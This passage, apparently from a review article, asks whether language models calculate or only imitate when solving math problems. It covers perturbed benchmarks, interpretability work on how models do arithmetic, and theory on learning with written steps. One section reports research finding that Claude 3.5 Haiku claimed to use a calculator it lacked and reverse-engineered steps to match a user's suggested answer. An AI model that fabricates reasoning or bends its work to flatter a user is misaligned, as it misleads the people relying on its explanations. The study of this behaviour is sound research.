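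The results also call for caution because some of the altered GSM8K problems may be faulty, as the researchers acknowledge, even though they kept only 39% of the candidates after automatic checks. Some models also wrote such long or badly formatted responses that the program may have missed the answer. On MAWPS and another simple collection, MultiArith, all three models got at least 96% of the altered problems right. So new numbers alone cause little trouble in short problems, and the evidence that they cause serious trouble in longer ones comes from models much weaker than the best of 2026.

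### Irrelevant sentences

Accuracy fell much more when Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to the problems. They call this variant GSM-NoOp, after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and the much smaller Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

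Accuracy fell by up to 65%, with the largest drop in Phi-3-mini, and even o1-preview's accuracy fell significantly. The researchers then added eight solved versions of the same question to the prompt, each without the irrelevant sentence, so that the prompt showed the right steps. This did not help the models that had done well on GSM8K, though some weaker models improved considerably.

These errors seem to come from relying on a familiar method. School problems usually mention a number because the solver needs it, and a small group that differs from the rest is often something to subtract. The added sentences may also be ambiguous, since people normally assume that a speaker has a reason for mentioning something. This explanation is weak for the kiwis, because a small kiwi is still a kiwi, but stronger for a story that mentions a discount without making clear whether it applies to the purchase.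 Mirzadeh and colleagues report that models often multiply when a problem mentions a discount, regardless of context, but how many of those cases are clear mistakes depends on the exact wording.

Adding sentences about something entirely different avoids most of the ambiguity. In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) inserted such sentences at random places in GSM8K problems and tested 13 models. Some were general facts without numbers, and others came from unrelated GSM8K problems and contained numbers. In the hardest condition, the irrelevant sentences outnumbered the original ones two to one.

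| Model | Original problems | One irrelevant sentence with numbers | Twice as many irrelevant sentences as original ones, with numbers | The same amount, without numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gemma-2-2b | 63.5% | 47.5% | 12.0% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.1% | 84.5% | 67.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 94.3% | 92.2% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2% | 95.2% | 94.1% | 95.5% |
| o3 | 97.4% | 95.7% | 93.9% | 96.7% |

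The extra numbers lowered accuracy far more than the extra text, but neither had much effect on the stronger models. On harder competition problems from the 2025 AIME, o3's accuracy fell more, from 88.7% to 80.7% in the hardest condition with numbers.

Some of the remaining errors are debatable. One problem asks how many ruined castles in Scotland are unmanned, then adds unrelated sentences from other GSM8K problems about a payment plan and four people with paintball guns. OpenAI's o3 correctly found that 44 castles are unmanned, but it also calculated the total payment and the number of guns. Sun and colleagues argue that these extra calculations suggest the model memorized the other problems, because the results are steps in their solutions. But adding an advance payment to nine instalments is the obvious thing to do with those numbers, so a model could do it without having memorized the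 original problem.

### Answers without a question

Sun and colleagues also repeated the SVAMP experiment with modern models, removing the last sentence of each GSM8K problem, which normally contains the question. Each of the 13 models still gave the expected answer to between 20% and 37% of the problems. GPT-4o scored 36.6% and o3 35.2%. The researchers read this as a sign of memorisation or pattern matching, and found that the models wrote the same steps as when the question was present.

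Models may remember the missing question, or they may guess it, which is often easy. In one example, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increases its value by 150%. Most people would guess that the question is how much profit he made. A score of 35% is hard to interpret without knowing how often people guess correctly. It would help to run the same test on newly written problems in the same style. If models produce the missing questions much more often for GSM8K than for the new problems, they probably remember GSM8K. If they do equally well on both, they have only learned which questions such problems usually end with.

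A story with no question has no answer, and a careful solver would ask what to calculate. Schoolchildren don't always ask either. In a French test from around 1980, teachers told primary pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked for the captain's age. Many pupils answered 36. They had learned that a school problem always has an answer and that combining the numbers will produce it. The children described by Boguraev and colleagues, who add up every number when they see the words "in total", have learned a similar rule.

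The school problems used to train a model contain the same regularities. The model's mistakes with the kiwis are therefore good evidence of imitation, in the sense of reusing a method, but they don't distinguish it from a child who works the same way. Mirzadeh and colleagues expect, without having measured it, that a pupil with real mathematical understanding would not vary so much when only the names change. If a pupil made a random slip on one question in twenty, their best and worst scores on 50 tests of 100 questions each would also differ by about 10 points.

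### Different wording

A model may fail because a sentence is hard to parse, even without new numbers or extra facts. In *Syntactic Blind Spots*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) collected the questions that five small open models got wrong and had a language model rewrite them. Each new version copied the grammatical structure of a question the model had answered correctly. In one example, a dragon's flames reach 1,000 feet and Polly can throw a javelin 400 feet, or three times as far when she holds a gemstone. The question is how far outside the flames she can stand and still hit the dragon. A model first answered 1,200 feet, the length of the throw. After the rewrite, it subtracted the reach of the flames and got the correct answer, 200 feet.

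Rewriting the questions raised accuracy on GSM8K by 4.3 to 11.7 percentage points. Llama with 8 billion parameters went from 75.4% to 83.3%. The models still failed on most of the rewritten questions. The researchers re-asked only questions that the model had got wrong, so its score could only go up, and some of the gain may come from having a second chance. A fair comparison would also rewrite the questions it got right and count how many it then got wrong. The rewriting model may also have made some problems clearer, which would help any reader.

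Williamson and colleagues also found that the GSM8K questions the models failed on scored higher for grammatical complexity. The score depends partly on length, although they describe it as independent of length, because one of its three terms counts nouns, names, numbers and verbs. Longer questions often need more steps, so this result can't show that grammar caused the failures. The rewriting experiment is better evidence of grammar's effect, which it suggests is modest in small models. The researchers compare the errors to those of human learners who apply a valid rule in the wrong place. They cite psychological studies in which even experienced solvers use a problem's surface features to choose a method.

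### When the usual method no longer works

Most of these tests leave the required method unchanged. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes changes that require a new method as well as changes that don't. Twelve doctoral students wrote two variants of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH. The simple variant has a different answer but can still be solved with the original method. The hard variant looks almost the same as the original problem, but the original method no longer works.

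In one example, ten people sit around a round table, and someone picks three of them at random to give presentations. The original problem is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three present in a particular order, and the first and third presenters must both sit next to the second. The second presenter must therefore sit in the middle, which happens in a third of the orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reasoned that all three must sit together and answered 1/12. It got the right answer in half of 20 attempts, and this mistake accounted for 30% of its errors.

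The researchers tested 18 models without access to a calculator or any other program.

| Model | Original problems | Simple variants | Hard variants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |

Comparing the three columns helps distinguish copying from reliance on a familiar method. A model that copies should fail on the simple variants. MetaMath-13B clearly did, solving 32.3% of the originals from MATH's training portion but only 7.3% of their simple variants. It showed no such drop on problems from the test portion, where it solved about 5% of the originals and 8% of the simple variants, so it had probably memorised some of its training problems. o1-mini did as well on the simple variants as on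 the originals but still lost about 16 points on the hard ones, which copying can't explain.

Part of the drop in accuracy occurs because the hard variants often involve larger numbers or more complicated expressions, and people would presumably do worse on them too. To estimate how many errors came from using the familiar method, the researchers read 20 wrong solutions from each of two models. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or assumptions. For o1-mini, that is about 8% of all the problems, though a sample of 20 makes this figure very uncertain.

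One of these errors involved a problem that originally asked for all integers n that satisfy an equation. The variant changed the equation and asked only for the smallest n, which is 10. In a quarter of its attempts, o1-mini found both 10 and 13 and gave both, as the original wording would have required. But Huang and colleagues found almost no responses that repeated the original solution word for word, so the models were not simply reciting.

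They also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped nearly every model on the simple variants. On the hard ones, it corrected some errors but caused others, and most models gained less than 5 points overall. A worked solution can mislead a model when the new problem only looks the same. The strongest models tested date from 2024 and early 2025. The best models of 2026 are much more capable, so the 16-point loss is not a good estimate for them.

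### An altered classic

A well-known exercise illustrates how a familiar argument can go wrong. It asks for a proof that among any n + 1 numbers chosen from 1 to 2n, two are coprime (they share no divisor greater than 1). The usual proof sorts the numbers into the n pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, ..., {2n − 1, 2n}. Since n + 1 numbers are chosen from only n pairs, at least one pair must have both its numbers chosen, and consecutive numbers are always coprime.

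If the range is extended to 2n + 1 and we still choose n + 1 numbers, the pairs leave 2n + 1 by itself. There are now n + 1 groups, so we can choose exactly one number from each. The selection can then avoid consecutive numbers, but only in one case. If no two chosen numbers are consecutive, each is at least 2 more than the one before, so the n gaps between them add up to at least 2n. That is the whole distance from 1 to 2n + 1, so every gap must be exactly 2 and the chosen numbers are 1, 3, 5, ..., 2n + 1. This set contains 1, which is coprime to everything, so the claim still holds, with one extra sentence in the proof.

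Vatter, a mathematics professor, sets this problem to first-year students. In *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, he describes giving the extended version to ChatGPT-5-Instant, a 2025 model that answers without long deliberation. The model almost always formed the pairs of the usual proof and set 2n + 1 aside. Then it often ignored the leftover number and claimed that the selection must include both numbers in some pair. At other times it addressed the gap, but with the false statement that an odd number is coprime to any even number (9 and 6 are a counterexample). In dozens of attempts, Vatter never saw it finish the proof correctly, although there are easy ways to do so. For example, grouping the numbers as {1}, {2, 3}, {4, 5}, ..., {2n, 2n + 1} works because the selection must include either both numbers in some pair or the number 1.

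The model failed on the extended version even though a correct proof had been on a public mathematics forum for over a decade. This counts against the claim that models fail only where nobody has written solutions, and fits better with reliance on a common argument that almost works. The same model correctly outlined how to find the share of prime numbers that have the form x² + 3y², which is a much more advanced problem. Solving it takes years of coursework, but the steps are standard for people with that training. Vatter remarks that he can't imagine a person who knows that theory also claiming that odd and even numbers are always coprime.

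ChatGPT-5-Thinking, which writes at length before it answers, solved the problem. Judging by the summaries of its reasoning, it began with the same flawed proof, found the mistake on checking, and failed to repair it. It then started again with a different approach and usually reached a correct proof within a couple of minutes. Vatter finds the restart strange because he would expect a person to sense how close the first attempt was. Still, the model detected that the familiar argument had failed and tried another, which the faster version never did.

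## What does a model compute while it writes a solution?

A model can reach the correct answer to an altered problem through more than one kind of calculation. Researchers can learn more by asking it about the intermediate steps. In one problem from *World Models for Math Story Problems* (Opedal, Stoehr and colleagues, 2023), Will has $83, spends $47 on a game and wants to know how many $4 toys he can buy with the rest. The answer is 9, and finding it seems to require knowing that he has $36 left. Opedal and colleagues asked GPT-3 about intermediate quantities like this one. When GPT-3 got the final answer right, it answered only 64% of the intermediate questions correctly, which they take as a sign of shortcuts. But GPT-3 is far behind current models, and a model may fail to answer a question about a quantity that it did use. Researchers have to examine the network itself to find out what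 it used.

### Reading and changing activations

The models in this section are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and units called neurons then transform the result. The numbers these components produce are called the model's activations.

Probing means training a small classifier on a model's activations to predict some fact, such as whether the model has already calculated Weng's pay per minute. If the classifier does well on new problems, the activations contain that fact in a form that is easy to read.

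A model may not use information that a probe can read from its activations. *COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) studied three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Before a model wrote anything, probes on many of its attention heads could predict whether it was likely to answer correctly. But when the researchers shifted activations in the most predictive heads towards the pattern for correct answers, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on a subset of MATH fell from 40.8% to 23.6%.

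An intervention tests whether the model uses an activation. The researcher changes the activation, often by replacing it with the value from a run on another problem, and observes the effect on the output.

### Word problems built from graphs

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained networks from scratch on text they had generated entirely themselves, to rule out copying. Their program first generates a random dependency graph, in which arrows show which quantities determine which others. It then writes a sentence for each stated relation, shuffles the sentences and adds a question about one of the quantities.

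In one of their easier problems, reworded for clarity, every dance studio holds 17 daypacks and every film studio holds 13 messenger backpacks. The number of film studios at Central High is the sum of those two numbers. Each film studio also holds daypacks, and their number is 12 more than its messenger backpacks and Central High's film studios combined. Two other sentences are about another school, Riverview High. The question is how many backpacks Central High has.

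To keep the numbers small, Ye and colleagues did all arithmetic modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after division by 23. Central High has 17 + 13 = 30 film studios, which becomes 7. Each studio has 12 + 13 + 7 = 32 daypacks, which becomes 9, so each has 9 + 13 = 22 backpacks when both types are counted. The total for Central High is 7 × 22 = 154, which becomes 16. The worked solution contains only these steps and never mentions Riverview High.

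The main network had 12 layers and a design based on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. In the harder problem set, the training solutions had at most 21 operations, and the researchers kept the solution patterns of the test problems out of training. A program checked every step as well as the answer. The network solved 99.5% of the test problems with 21 operations, 96.0% of those with 28 and 84.3% of those with 32. The researchers estimated that there are at least 90 trillion possible patterns for solutions with 21 operations alone, far too many for a network with about 100 million parameters to store.

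The number of layers mattered more than the number of parameters. A 20-layer network solved 87.4% of the 32-operation problems, while a 4-layer network with about twice as many parameters solved 27.3%.

On ordinary test problems, the networks' correct solutions almost never included a quantity that the answer didn't need. To write such a solution, a network has to identify the necessary quantities before it begins, because even the first step could compute an unnecessary one. To test for this, Ye and colleagues added the name of a quantity to the end of the problem and trained a classifier, called a probe, on the resulting activations. They kept the network fixed, apart from a small adjustment to its input layer. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters, and it did much worse.

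Before the network had written any of the solution, the probe predicted whether a quantity was necessary with 99.6% accuracy on problems with 21 operations and 95.5% on those with 32. Probes on the deeper layers were better at identifying necessary quantities many steps away from the one in the question. This suggests that the network works backwards from the question, layer by layer. Other probes identified which quantities the network had already calculated, their values, and which ones it could calculate next.

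The networks' mistakes are the best evidence that these probes detect information the networks use. When given a randomly chosen question in place of the original, the networks sometimes calculated a quantity they didn't need. On the longest problems, this happened 1,566 times in correct solutions, and in 76% of those cases the probe had already classified the quantity as necessary. Across all quantities, the probe was right 92% of the time. So most of the unnecessary calculations seem to come from a faulty plan rather than random sampling. This evidence is still correlational, because a probe reads activations without changing them.

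### Davis's criticism

Within days, Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published a review titled *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* (2024). He accepts that the networks learned to write the shortest solutions and finds this rather interesting, but he considers the other claims false, misleading or unimportant.

Davis disputes the claim that the problems are highly diverse. Every sentence follows nearly the same template, and many are nonsense as English. Even 90 trillion patterns is not many for solutions of 21 steps. Davis puts the variety at about 3.9 choices per step for the 15-operation problems, although his formula gives about 4.5. By comparison, he estimates that there are more than 10^50 meaningful English sentences of 15 words. The arithmetic also doesn't match real situations, since seven children with 20 cookies each would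 have two cookies in total. A problem from GSM8K, by contrast, requires a reader to understand that when Mrs. Lim sells some milk, she has less milk and more money.

Davis is equally unimpressed by success on the longer test problems, which differ from the training problems only in length. He compares this to training a classifier to tell cats from toasters and finding that it can also tell dogs from blenders.

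Davis also disputes Ye and colleagues' claim that the networks learned a skill beyond what their training data required. The claim rests on their finding that, before the question appeared, a probe could read which quantities depended on which others, including quantities that turned out to be irrelevant. Davis replies that the networks were trained to predict the next token, and that knowing the dependencies probably helps with that.

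He expects the reply that the setting was deliberately idealised, as settings often are in physics. In that case, he says, the researchers should have used plain equations modulo 23 and said so in the title. Ye and colleagues had already declined to claim that their findings apply directly to models like GPT-4. They defend the artificial problems as a way to rule out contamination, and note that GPT-4 made similar mistakes on them, such as calculating quantities it didn't need.

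Davis is right that the study can't show how a model understands a story about milk. His objection to the lack of diversity matters less for the question of imitation, because 90 trillion patterns are too many to memorise even if every sentence looks alike. Extending a method to longer problems is also harder than his comparison implies, given how badly the 4-layer network did, though that network had already fallen to 71.7% at 21 operations. His point about next-token prediction strengthens the case against the sceptical view. If predicting solution text rewards a network for working out dependencies that no solution spells out, the network can learn to calculate through training to imitate that text.

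### Simple rules for 226 − 68

Ye and colleagues deliberately made the arithmetic easy, so their study shows little about how a model gets from "226 − 68 =" to "158". Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues investigated this in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), using four open models, including GPT-J and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. None had been specially trained in arithmetic, and each wrote its answer immediately, as a single token.

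Researchers used interventions to find which components of a model matter for arithmetic. For example, they ran a model on "21 + 17 =", saved the activation of one component, and inserted it while the model was working on "226 − 68 =". If the output moved from 158 towards 38, the component mattered. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads carried the two numbers and the operation to the equals sign, where neurons in the middle and later layers produced the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough for most of the model's arithmetic performance.

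Many of these neurons followed a simple rule. One responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of the answers in that range. Others responded when a particular number was even or fell within a certain range. Each neuron contributed a little to the score of the right answer. Suppose one rule raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another those ending in 8, and a third those from 140 to 165. Only 158 satisfies all three.

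Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, and they tested it by switching neurons off. When they disabled all the neurons that followed one type of rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Disabling neurons that matched several of a problem's rules lowered accuracy far more than disabling the same number of unrelated neurons. The problems the model got wrong had plenty of applicable rules, so its errors seemed to come mainly from rules that gave the right answer too little support.

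### Addition by turning circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found a more orderly picture in three similar models, including GPT-J. They studied the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Within the activations for a number a, they found a part that grew steadily with a and parts that repeated with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

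Each cosine and sine together give a position on a circle. On the circle with period 10, for example, 36 and 46 are at the same point, because both end in 6. To add two numbers, a model can add their turns around each circle. For 36 + 59, this gives:

| Period of the circle | Turn for 36 | Turn for 59 | Combined turn, without full circles | What it says about the sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
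| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | It is odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | Its last two digits are 95 |

The circle with period 100 would be enough if the activations were exact. But neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96. Neighbouring last digits are 36 degrees apart on the circle with period 10, so they are much easier to distinguish.

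Kantamneni and Tegmark confirmed with interventions that the models use these patterns. They ran GPT-J on one sum and replaced the first number's activation with a reconstruction of a different number's activation, built from only the nine terms above. This raised the score of the new sum's answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the complete activation and 3.1 for a reconstruction from nine powers of the number. They also found that attention heads brought the patterns for the two numbers together, neurons in layers 14 to 18 built the pattern for the sum, and later layers turned it into an answer.

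The researchers couldn't isolate how the neurons combine the two patterns, but they suspect the neurons use the trigonometric identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The patterns explained less of the models' behaviour on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic patterns as only part of the mechanism, but the two accounts may largely describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds whenever the sum ends in 5 follows a simple rule, and its response also repeats with period 10. The disagreement is partly about whether many such neurons working together count as an algorithm.

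### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the same sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Their method, described in *Circuit Tracing*, replaces parts of the model with a more readable network trained to approximate them. They then follow how this network's features (units with a recognisable meaning) influence one another.

The model calculated 36 + 59 along two paths at once. One path added something near 36 to something near 60 and produced a result near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

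No step in this calculation carries a 1. The approximate path determines the tens digit, so it only has to be accurate to within about 5. A larger error would presumably give an answer that is wrong by exactly 10. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15 and carried the 1. It then said it had added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9, which is how people explain addition in the text it trained on. The researchers traced the sum again with this question in the prompt and found the same two paths.

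The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts that don't mention addition. In one, the model had to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1995. The model reached the final 5 by adding 36 to 1959, and when the researchers swapped in the feature for adding 9 and 9, it predicted 1998 instead. This use of an addition feature to predict a citation year is hard to explain as copying.

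The model seems to have memorised that 6 + 9 ends in 5, as most people have. But it combined that fact with an estimate to get an answer it didn't need to have stored. Together with the work on open models, this suggests that models can add without recalling whole sums or using the method taught at school. Tracing answers to training documents also pointed to shared methods rather than stored results.

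### Do the written steps cause the answer?

Claude's account of carrying the 1 was wrong, but Claude gave it after answering, so the account can't have caused the answer. A chain of thought could cause the answer, because the model writes it before answering. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

There is good evidence that writing steps helps, such as the experiment in which Wei and colleagues replaced the steps with dots. Dutta and colleagues got three models to write steps by intervening on their activations. They told the models to answer briefly and without explanation, then shifted the activations of a few attention heads that strongly influence the output. The models began to write short derivations, and their accuracy on GSM8K rose by 16 points on average. In one problem, Mary gets 1 kg of milk from each of 15 sheep and 2 kg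 from each of another 15. Llama 3.1 8B answered 15 kg before the intervention. Afterward, it wrote out 15 + 30 and answered 45 kg. The shift may also have improved the calculation directly, so the written steps may not account for all of the gain.

But a model can also write steps that don't reflect its calculation. The Anthropic researchers compared examples from Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model worked it out from the square root of 64, and its written step matched that calculation. When a problem required the cosine of 23423, which the model couldn't calculate directly, it claimed to have used a calculator that it didn't have. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation in that case, though their method can miss some of what the model computes.

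In the last case, the model again needed the cosine of 23423 and then had to multiply it by 5, but the user said they had got 4 as the final answer. The model divided 4 by 5 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers suppressed the features for the user's answer or for the division, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the user's answer, the model's steps led to the new one. In the square root problem, the model calculated 8 as the root of 64 whatever answer the user suggested.

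These cases show that faithful and unfaithful steps both occur in mathematics, even in the same model. They don't show how often each occurs, because the researchers chose the prompts with a good idea of what they would find. The unfaithful steps appeared where the model couldn't do the calculation, and one also depended on a hint. Most school problems have neither feature, so the steps in an ordinary solution are probably more reliable than these examples might suggest.

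Even a faithful solution leaves out much of the computation behind it. If a model writes "36 + 59 = 95" and uses the 95 in its next step, the written result helps cause the final answer, but the text doesn't show the two paths that produced the 95. Human solutions leave out the same kind of detail.

### From simple sums to the systems of 2026

The mechanisms may not carry over to newer models. Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark studied models that read a number such as 226 as a single token. Other models, such as Google's Gemma 2, read each digit separately and also need a way to combine them. Even among Kantamneni and Tegmark's three models, the circular pattern for the sum explained less in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two. Larger models could well have learned other methods, and 2026 systems can also write out a long calculation and check it instead of producing the answer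 in a single token.

The more general finding should carry over to stronger models, because it concerns what next-token training can produce. Despite his objections, Davis accepts that a large language model might be able to do whatever the small networks can. If small networks and older models learned to calculate from text, there is little reason to assume that much stronger models only recall text.

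The largest gap in this research is how a model decides which calculation to do, which is much of the difficulty in a word problem. The studies of arithmetic follow a model after it has made that decision. The Anthropic researchers leave open how Claude recognises that a citation or a table requires addition. Ye and colleagues studied how a network selects its steps, but in problems that state every basic relation outright. Neither study explains how a model works out that it should subtract when it reads that Mrs. Lim sells her milk.

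## Why are problems harder to learn without written steps?

Ye and colleagues trained their networks on solutions that showed every step, and the networks learned from them which quantities to calculate. When Cobbe and colleagues trained GPT-3 on problems and final answers alone, it solved only about a quarter as many GSM8K problems as it did when trained on written steps. Learning theorists have found tasks that a network learns quickly from written steps but can't learn from answers alone in any practical amount of time. Their theorems are the most precise version of the claim that models depend on worked solutions.

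### A hidden set of bits

Most of these theorems concern a task called parity. Someone secretly chooses k positions in a string of n bits. The learner sees many random strings, each labeled with whether the chosen positions contain an odd number of ones, and must learn to label new strings. With n = 30 and k = 10, there are 30,045,015 possible sets of positions.

Suppose a learner that sees only answers guesses nine of the ten positions correctly and gets one wrong. Its prediction is correct whenever the bit it wrongly included equals the bit it missed, which happens half the time. Every other wrong guess of ten positions is also correct half the time, even one with all ten positions wrong. The learner therefore can't tell from its accuracy when it is close, so it can't improve its guess gradually.

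A worked solution to this problem lists the running parity of the ten chosen bits, and the tenth entry is the answer. If the first four bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the list begins 1, 1, 0, 1. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next chosen bit. The learner can therefore find each chosen bit separately, by checking which of the 30 positions accounts for the change from one entry to the next. With ten steps and 30 candidates per step, it has about 300 possibilities to check instead of 30 million.

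### Enough information, but a weak signal

The answers alone do contain enough information to find the set. Let x₁ to x₃₀ be the bits of one string and y its answer, with 1 for odd. Let each s be 1 if its position belongs to the hidden set and 0 otherwise. Then every example gives an equation:

s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + ... + s₃₀x₃₀ = y (modulo 2)

A little over 30 random examples are usually enough to determine every s, and a computer can solve the equations almost instantly by Gaussian elimination, the standard method for simultaneous linear equations.

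Neural networks don't usually learn by combining examples in this way. Training averages over many examples to find the gradient, which gives the direction of change in the parameters that lowers the loss fastest. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, build on an older theorem that limits what this average can reveal about the hidden set:

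variance of the gradient ≤ F² / N

Here N is the number of possible sets, and F is an upper bound on how strongly the model's output responds to its parameters. The variance measures how much the gradient differs between possible sets. In the 30-bit example, the typical difference is at most about F/5,500. With 32 positions hidden among 64, it is at most F divided by about 1.4 billion, so tiny errors in the gradient can hide the difference.

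The difficulty therefore comes from a kind of training, and even then there are exceptions. The theorem that rules out learning assumes an especially unhelpful pattern of errors. A network trained on a few examples at a time can also learn parity if it starts from specially constructed parameters, though developers normally start from random ones. For ordinary fully connected networks, *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a conjecture that the number of updates grows at least as fast as n^(k−1), where n is the length of the strings. With k = 10, doubling n would multiply that bound by 512.

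### What step supervision can make learnable

Step supervision means training on the intermediate steps as well as the answer. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022), Wies, Levine and Shashua say they are the first to prove that it can make an unlearnable task learnable. They studied a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one token at a time, on a parity task: deciding whether a hidden set containing half the bits in a string has an odd or even number of 1s. The steps gave the parity of pairs of bits in the hidden set, then of pairs of pairs, and so on up to the answer. With these steps, the number of updates the network needs grows only as a fixed power of the string's length, but without them, its accuracy stays near 50% unless the number of updates grows exponentially.

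During training, the network received the correct earlier steps before predicting each new one, a practice called teacher forcing. At test time it had to use its own steps, but the proof shows that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the chances of error at each step. If each of 31 steps has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the final answer is wrong at most 3.1% of the time. Wies and colleagues also tested a transformer the size of BERT, a Google language model from 2018. On 32-bit strings, it learned easily with the steps but learned nothing from answers alone in more than 2 million updates.

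They then extended the result to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Any such calculation breaks down into simple logic gates, and a network can learn it if the training data gives the output of each gate. Without those outputs, no efficient algorithm can learn some of these functions, provided that standard assumptions in cryptography hold. So although Gaussian elimination can learn parity without intermediate steps, no similar method works for all tasks. The positive half of the theorem has limited practical use, since no human solution records every gate. They don't establish how many steps a solution can leave out.

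Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn parity in a single update with teacher forcing. They built in the operation that combines two bits, so the network only had to learn which two to combine, and they chose the size of the update to suit the proof. Their experiments used smaller updates, 100,000 strings of 64 bits and 32 hidden positions. A network trained on answers alone never did better than guessing. One trained on the steps without teacher forcing also failed, because its early mistakes left later steps with nothing useful to build on, but it succeeded when a filter held back the later steps until the earlier ones carried information.

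Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, tried to characterise the tasks that have this problem. Their measure, the globality degree, is the smallest number of input tokens that a learner must consider together to learn anything useful about the answer, if it also knows how often each token occurs. In the 30-bit example the degree is 10, because any nine bits give no information about the answer. Writing out the running parity lowers it to 2. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer trained from scratch can efficiently learn to beat guessing if and only if the degree stays constant as the problems grow. They call this obstacle the globality barrier.

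Another of their tasks shows a graph and asks whether two points are connected. The graph is either one large loop or two loops half its size. A network with 10 million parameters couldn't learn this in 100,000 updates once the smaller loops had seven points each. Abbe and colleagues proved that training fails on a variant of this task, under several technical assumptions, but they haven't proved the general conjecture. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) still describes it as unproven. For the task of deciding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of 1s, the paper derives a much better learning guarantee with written steps than without them.

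Being able to write intermediate text doesn't remove the barrier by itself. Abbe and colleagues extended their proof to a model that can write any text before answering but is trained only on its final answer. When they taught a model to write out the path around the loop, it learned easily, but after training on paths of six steps it failed on paths of twelve. It succeeded on the longer paths when each step could use only the question and the previous step, which kept it from learning a fixed-length procedure.

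Written steps sometimes matter more for learning than for answering. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses a training method that first gives a transformer all the steps for parity problems, then replaces them in stages with blank padding until it answers directly. By the end, the network's layers do the calculation that was previously written out.

### Steps scattered across different texts

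Step supervision requires someone to have written the steps for a problem in order. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, studied a weaker condition, in which each step appears somewhere in the training text but no text contains the whole chain. A page about France may name its capital and a page about Paris may describe its climate, while no page describes the climate of France's capital. A model can connect them by writing "the capital of France is Paris" before it answers. If A affects C only through B, this amounts to using:

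P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) P(B | A), over all values of B

To test this, researchers generated random networks of 100 yes-or-no variables that influenced one another and trained a small transformer on a million samples from each. The samples usually showed only neighbouring variables, and certain pairs never appeared together. The model predicted one member of such a pair from the other more accurately if it first generated values for other variables, and it could choose useful ones itself. This benefit almost disappeared when the samples showed nearly all the variables at once. It also depended on the samples grouping variables that influenced each other, because otherwise the model had no reliable relationships to combine.

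Prystawski and colleagues also proved, for a simple case, that intermediate steps reduce error. Their theorem assumes that the variables form a single chain, that the model trains only on adjacent pairs, and that it perfectly minimizes a loss that includes a term favouring uniform guesses. Such a model can only guess when asked directly about two distant variables.

This result weakens the sceptical argument, because no sample contained a worked solution to the questions the model had to answer. For the problem about Weng, a model could learn from one text how many minutes are in an hour, and from another how to calculate pay from an hourly rate. But the next fact was easier to find in this experiment than it usually is in ordinary text. The researchers had deliberately chosen networks with strong links, and the model could list variables in the same format as its training samples until it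 reached the one it was asked about.

### When steps are rare

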